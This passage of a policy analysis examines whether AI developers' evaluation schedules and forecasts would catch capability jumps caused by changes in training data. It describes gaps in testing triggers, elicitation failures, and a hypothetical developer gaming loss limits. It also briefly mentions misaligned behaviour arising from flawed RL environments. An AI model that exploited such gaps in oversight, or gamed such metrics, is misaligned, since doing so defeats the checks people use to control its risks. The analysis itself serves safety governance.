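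The loss forecast can go wrong too, especially when it is based on small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters and found that small ones are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They couldn't reliably fit a trend with 16 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 they could predict the loss of a model several times larger. When they extrapolated much further, fits to different samples of runs gave diverging predictions, mainly because the fits had very different estimates of E, the loss that remains however large the model gets.

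They recommend small experiments for improving a model's design, where the data stay fixed and a lower loss reliably means a more capable model. They don't extend this recommendation to experiments that change the data, because loss is then no longer a reliable measure of capability.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasts are hardest when every existing model scores near zero. Snell and colleagues got round this by fine-tuning weak models on the task, which makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and more so with more examples. They described performance as flat until the loss falls to a certain level, E, and rising in a straight line after that:

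performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

They then fitted a curve for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples and extrapolated it to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. On MMLU, they could predict successfully from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K and about 2 times on the other two tasks. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those models could already do the task.

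Under Hoffmann's formula, an error of 0.1 is also equivalent to about a fivefold difference in compute for a 10-billion-parameter model, which is more than the longest lead they achieved. Many of their predictions were much closer, but a forecast that barely met their standard could badly misjudge which model would gain the ability.

The method can detect the effect of new data if the developer fine-tunes checkpoints trained on those data. It correctly predicted that OpenLLaMA V2 would gain the MMLU ability before V1. It would probably miss the effect of a source that the small checkpoints hadn't learned from at all, as with the invented biographies below their critical mixing ratio.

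van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, greatly extended the range of such forecasts. They give weak models part of the answer, so that even small ones score above zero. One way is to show the model the first part of a worked solution, and another is to hide a random share of the solution's words. A third combines the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They then fit one curve to every model at every level of help:

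accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)/(1 + e^(−z))), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm of model size or training compute, and H is the amount of help. F is a floor, and A and B set the top and bottom of the S-curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model working alone.

They tested this on Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe. Using the third kind of help and models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of its true score, 25.9%. The prediction from an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

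This weakens the argument that nobody can forecast an ability from models that lack it. But Delphi was the only family known to follow a single data recipe, and the forecast assumes that larger models will be trained with the same recipe. A developer that changes the corpus would have to train a new series of small models. The results also depended on averaging several copies of each small model. With one copy of each, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, so a forecaster could easily mistake random variation for the effect of new data.

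### Why most recent forecasts were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated progress. In 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in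 September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the result yet.

Forecasts can be far too low even when a capability has no threshold. Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress looks on a percentage scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% can be followed by one from 10% to 20%. His forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes, as one would expect if he had misjudged the speed of a trend.

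The FrontierMath scores are compatible with smooth progress. If the log-odds of success had risen at a constant rate from 40% in December to 94% in September, the score would have been about 66% in March and 85% in June. But a forecaster who expected the old rate would have been badly surprised by all of these scores.

If a change in data pushed one ability past a threshold, that ability should run far ahead of its forecast while unrelated abilities stay close to theirs. Todd instead found that forecasts were too low for mathematics, programming, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and company revenue. Faster progress in general explains this better than a separate threshold for each. Mathematics beat its forecasts by an especially wide margin, but developers were also improving RL and giving models more computing time to answer, so the margin isn't evidence that data were the cause.

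### Stating the chance of a jump

A wider error range around the trend is a poor way to allow for thresholds, because it makes every outcome a little less certain when the real concern is one particular kind of error. A forecaster can instead give the trend forecast and a separate probability, q, that new data will make a named ability jump. The chance of a high score is then:

P(high) = (1 − q) × P(high on trend) + q × P(high after a jump)

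Suppose the ability is finding and exploiting a certain type of software flaw without help. If the trend holds, the next model will probably succeed about 5% of the time, with a 1% chance that it will succeed more than half the time. A forecaster sees a 10% chance that the new data will cause a jump in ability, and an 80% chance that such a jump would bring the success rate above half. The overall chance of a success rate above half is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 9%. Almost all of that comes from the possible jump, so a more precise estimate of the trend would hardly change the result.

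The probability should differ between abilities and should rise when there are specific reasons to expect a jump:

- The developer has multiplied the relevant data several times over in one step, or raised its share of the mixture above an estimated critical ratio.
- The new data are uniform, such as exercises made from templates, and the ability needs every step to be right.
- Loss on text about the subject is falling much faster than loss on general text.
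- Models trained on the new data gain much more from fine-tuning or hints than earlier models with the same general loss.
- The model's internal workings change in a way that has come before similar abilities.

The last sign, a change inside the network before its performance improves, is the least developed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes one study in which attention patterns for syntax formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and rapid improvement followed. To use this sign, evaluators would need to know which internal change to look for, which is harder for an ability that no model has yet shown.

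A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to adjust the probability of a jump. If they start at 5% and see a sign that is three times as common before a jump as otherwise, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. Several of these signs tend to occur together, so multiplying their effects as if they were independent would overstate the probability.

Published records of frontier models never isolate the effect of data, so forecasters have to use judgement to set the starting probability. They can check that judgement by writing down, before a model is trained, the probability that each ability will jump. If they give each of fifty abilities a 10% chance of jumping, about five should do so. If none do, or fifteen do, they should revise their next estimates.

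## Would tests scheduled by effective compute catch a data-driven jump?

If a forecast can miss a jump, developers have to find it by testing. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could seriously help with, for example, cyberattacks, biological weapons or unsupervised AI research. The most thorough ones are slow. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes simulations in which novices work through the main steps of an attack with and without a model, to measure how much the model helps. Developers couldn't repeat that for every checkpoint, so they need a rule for when to test.

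From 2023, leading developers based that rule on effective compute. This makes sense for abilities that improve along with a model's general performance, but an ability that depends on a data threshold can improve out of step with it.

### Measuring effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods and data. It is the amount of compute an older recipe would need to get the same result.

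One way to estimate effective compute is from the pretraining loss. Suppose a developer's old recipe follows Hoffmann's formula with 20 tokens per parameter. Training a 10-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²² operations and reaches a loss of 2.133. A new recipe reaches 2.050 with the same compute. To match that loss, the old recipe would have needed 20 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²² operations, so effective compute has grown fourfold. For a model that starts at 100 billion parameters, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by only about 0.042.

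Benchmark scores give another way to estimate effective compute. Epoch AI combines the trend in capability scores with data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from better software. To estimate a single model's effective compute, suppose that scores under the old recipe rise by 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A new model that scores 5 points higher than an old-recipe model trained with the same compute has 10^(5/8), or about 4.2, times the effective compute.

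The two methods can give very different estimates. Judged by loss, OpenAI's o3 had almost the same effective compute as GPT-4o. But o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. At a hypothetical 8 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that lead implies o3 had more than 500 times as much.

### The early schedules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, counted algorithmic improvements as scaling, along with extra compute. It gave loss as an example of how to track effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* followed in a beta version that December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three used effective compute to decide when to test, but with different intervals:

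| Framework | Growth in effective compute between tests | Calendar limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None fixed |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar progress |

Anthropic lengthened its calendar limit because testing every three months had pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. More frequent testing can therefore make tests less thorough, even at a company with plenty of computing power.

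Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) measured the fourfold step in effective compute by performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. The policy required no further testing if a model fell short of that step and six months of improvements hadn't accumulated, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

The six-month calendar limit could easily matter more than the fourfold compute limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, the fourfold rise would take less than four months.

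### What the frameworks require now

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

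The 30-day rule doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. If new data gave an internal model dangerous knowledge of biology but left it otherwise unchanged, Anthropic might not have to publish anything about it until the next Risk Report or a release. Even a release might not require an analysis, because a model with one new skill may not count as "significantly more capable".

The consequences of a worrying result have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

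OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework tied testing mainly to deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

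Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Tests are increasingly scheduled by judgement and stage of deployment rather than by numerical triggers. A review at a fixed stage has a clear advantage for catching data-driven jumps because it happens even if effective compute has barely changed.

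### An ability that appears between two tests

Suppose a developer tests models each time effective compute grows fourfold, at 1, 4 and 16 units. An ability rises from 10% to 90% of its final level between 5 and 7.5 units, a transition width of 1.5 times. The ability is almost absent in the test at 4 units and fully formed by the test at 16. Any model between 7.5 and 16 units has the ability, but the developer hasn't tested for it at that scale.

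How often this happens depends on the ratio between the two factors. If the transition is equally likely to begin anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that no test falls inside it is

1 − ln(w)/ln(s)

where w is the transition width and s is the growth between tests, provided that s is at least as large as w. For a width of 1.5:

| Growth between tests | Chance that no test falls inside the transition | Tests per hundredfold growth |
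|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 77% | 2.6 |
| 4 times | 71% | 3.3 |
| 2 times | 42% | 6.6 |
| 1.5 times | 0% | 11.4 |

Catching every transition of this width would take more than three times as many tests as the fourfold schedule. The chance of catching one improves a little if the width of 1.5 refers to data and the developer enlarges the model and the corpus by the same factor. Compute then grows with the square of the data, so the transition covers a 2.25-fold range of compute, and the fourfold schedule misses it 42% of the time.

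Anthropic's original policy also called for a safety margin, with tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from danger. If the transition is narrow, the tests may detect nothing that early. For example, if the ability follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute with a width of 1.5, then at a sixth of the compute needed for half the final level, the ability is at less than a hundred-millionth of its final level. A margin of six helps only if evaluators test for something that develops earlier, such as the separate skills that the dangerous task combines.

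Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict a margin's size. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That was a reasonable reading of average scores at the time, but the reasoning fails for a capability that appears suddenly at a data-driven threshold.

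### A hazardous domain that grows tenfold

Testing at smaller increases in effective compute doesn't help if effective compute hardly changes. Suppose a developer raises the share of text about a hazardous subject from 0.1% to 1% of training tokens, while the model, the total number of tokens and the compute stay the same. Suppose also that the loss on that subject falls by 1 nat. The model then gives the correct next token about 2.7 times as much probability as before, which is a large improvement.

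If the subject makes up only 0.1% of the held-out text, however, the average loss falls by only 0.001. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, about 3% more compute would produce the same fall, whereas a fourfold trigger requires 300% more. The net fall is even smaller because the extra hazardous text has displaced 0.9% of the other data. By Hoffmann's formula, this displacement raises the average loss by about 0.0004, cancelling more than a third of the fall.

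Using held-out text that matches the new training mixture wouldn't solve the problem. The hazardous subject would make up 1% of that text, so its improvement would lower the average loss by 0.01, equivalent to using about 1.4 times the compute. That is still below OpenAI's old trigger of a twofold increase, the most sensitive of the three.

The schedule is less certain to miss a jump if the developer measures effective compute with tests in dangerous domains, as Anthropic did under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A large gain in virology might then count as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute. But this works only if the automated tests cover the right skill and the developer doesn't dilute the result by averaging it with many unrelated scores.

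### Can a small slice of data matter that much?

The best evidence comes from removing hazardous text instead of adding it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of mid-training data. For some of the models, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and in some versions of the filter a small classifier then checked the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute and removed less than a tenth of the pretraining documents.

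On the stricter versions of the test, the filtered models' knowledge related to biological threats fell close to chance, with no observed decline in unrelated abilities. A scheduler that tracked general performance would therefore have treated the filtered and unfiltered models as equivalent, although they differed greatly in their knowledge of biological threats.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards applied after pretraining could withstand. This suggests that the original models had learned something from the removed text, and that filtering did more than change how the models answered questions.

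The filtering experiment also weakens the case for a very sharp threshold. If a little hazardous text were enough to produce the whole ability, the fine-tuning attacks should have succeeded quickly, and they didn't. But late fine-tuning differs from mixing text into pretraining. The experiment also compared filters rather than a series of rising mixing ratios, so it doesn't show how wide the transition is.

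These results are also limited because the main tests measured knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous ability, and nobody attempted to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool may recover much of what the filter removed. The models also had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, which can learn from rarer sources.

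### Would a test before release be enough?

Developers also test models before releasing them, which could catch a new ability in both failure cases. These tests measure the ability directly, so it doesn't matter why it appeared or whether it showed up in the average loss.

This is a strong reply, and a recent case supports it. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach the critical cybersecurity level, then gathered more evidence and concluded that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that with suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company required stronger safeguards for its release. Nothing indicates that a change in data caused the ability, but the tests would have worked equally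 well if it had.

Tests before release don't cover the period when only the developer has the model. Anthropic published losses for models from August and September 2026, and according to 机器之心 those models were still unreleased in early December. During such a period, a model can write code, run experiments or help train its successor, and someone could steal it. OpenAI's review before staff use covers part of this period, but not the research stage, when a model may already be acting in test environments.

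RL after a test can also make the result out of date by turning a base model's rare successes into reliable ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. As of September 2026, the company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

Tests also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much. By February 2026 it had a different problem, because Claude Opus 4.6 did so well that ruling out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job required more subjective judgement than Anthropic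 wanted. Pre-release tests are the most important safeguard in the second failure case, but they can miss an ability if the elicitation is poor or if nobody thought to test for it.

### Watching the data directly

In the second failure case, a trigger based on the composition of the data would fire immediately. A developer could use a classifier to estimate how much of each corpus concerns certain hazardous subjects, and run the relevant evaluations whenever that amount doubles. The rise from 0.1% to 1% is more than three doublings. The classifier would need little compute, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered an entire corpus using less than 1% of the training compute, and the trigger would operate before training began.

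It should also allow for model size, because a larger model can learn from a rarer source. If the critical mixing ratio falls as 1/M^1.152, as Gu and colleagues measured, tripling the number of parameters has the same effect as multiplying the source's share by about 3.5. A developer could therefore track

r × M^1.152

for each subject, where r is the mixing ratio and M is the number of parameters, and test when this figure doubles. The exponent comes from much smaller models, so it could be wrong at the frontier. Even a rough adjustment would be better than assuming that an unchanged share means an unchanged risk.

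The trigger would still miss some changes. Rewriting a source more compactly can make each fact appear several times more often while the source's share of the data stays the same, so the developer would also need to count repeated facts, which is harder than counting tokens. The trigger would also miss an ability assembled from harmless pieces, such as ordinary knowledge of programming and networks. In cybersecurity, it might fire constantly because defensive and offensive material overlap so much.

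### Checkpoints and trial fine-tuning

Mid-training is a good time for extra tests because the data mixture changes in one step. Testing only before and after the phase would show that an ability had appeared, but testing several checkpoints would show how fast. The checkpoints should be spaced by a roughly constant ratio of tokens read on the subject. If a model has read 1 billion such tokens before mid-training and will have read 10 billion by the end, tests at about 1.5, 2.3, 3.4, 5.1, 7.6 and 10 billion would place at least one test within or at the edge of any transition that spans a 1.5-fold increase in those tokens. Testing every 2 billion tokens would leave a threefold gap at the start, from 1 billion to 3 billion.

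Saving checkpoints costs little, but evaluating them can be expensive. Tests of a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls also tend to underestimate what the model has learned. A sensible compromise would be to run cheap automated tests on each checkpoint and thorough ones only if the results change.

A short round of fine-tuning before each test would make it much more informative, because fine-tuning removes some of the confusion caused by test formats and can bring out an ability early. Snell and colleagues used this method to make forecasts about 2 to 4.3 times ahead in compute, depending on the task. With tests after every fourfold increase, the longest lead would just cover the gap between two tests, and the shortest would cover half of it.

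Fine-tuning for this purpose takes little compute compared with pretraining. The largest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the tokens their models had trained on. The main burdens are security and staff time, because the developer has to make a more dangerous version of its own model and keep it secure. A short trial would also miss abilities that need a long RL run.

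### Trigger points in European rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers choose many of the points that trigger an evaluation. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model with systemic risk on the market, and to lighter evaluations during development at points they must describe and justify. The Code's examples include time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute and the tools a model can use.

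Data composition isn't among those examples, but the list is open, so a developer could add it. How the Code performs in the second failure case depends on which triggers the developer chooses. A trigger based on training compute wouldn't prompt a test, while one set at the end of mid-training would, even if no other number had changed. The Code's flexibility keeps the burden down, but it also means that weak triggers may stay in place unless the EU's AI Office objects. Developers must generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, a backstop similar to Anthropic's old calendar limit.

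Triggers based on raw compute are much less precise. The compute used in a single run is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it doesn't account for better methods or better data. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that figure, including some that advanced the frontier. Caputo (2025) makes a related objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, arguing that laws built around the scale of pretraining fit poorly when progress shifts to reasoning at the time of use.

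### Limits on the loss itself

Pachocki proposes that developers go beyond scheduling tests and agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone might be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

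The main advantage of scheduling tests by loss is that it reflects efficiency improvements that raw compute misses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better basis than compute for this reason. Loss is also available as soon as pretraining ends, before RL or deployment.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss misses progress from RL, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, developers could raise a model's measured loss with very little effort and without making the model weaker. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

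*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the second objection with a hypothetical model that is highly capable but never uses the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would spot this crude trick, but a developer might choose training data that worsen the loss more subtly, and it could be unclear whether that counted as cheating.

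Even honest developers would need a common unit. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would put them closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character instead would remove this difference.

A limit would also leave companies free to keep improving their methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions this as one of Anthropic's concerns. Larsen and colleagues worry that the unused improvements could leak or produce a rapid catch-up once the limit ended. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because even a temporary delay has value and the companies could improve the standard over time, but they would prefer a limit that also restricted progress in training methods.

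A limit on average loss offers almost no protection against a data-driven jump in a narrow field, whether crossing the limit triggers tests or is forbidden. The tenfold rise in hazardous text moves the average by 0.001 or less. New specialised data can even slightly raise the loss on general text, so the more dangerous model would appear further from the limit.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would capture the gains from RL far better than loss does. But overall capability is also an average, so it could hide a new skill in one hazardous subject. Separate losses for each subject would be more useful, since the same change that moves the average loss by 0.001 moves the loss on the hazardous subject by 1. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build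 a shared test set for all frontier developers. That party could include restricted sections on virology or software exploits, report only the loss on each section, and call for dangerous-capability tests when one fell sharply.
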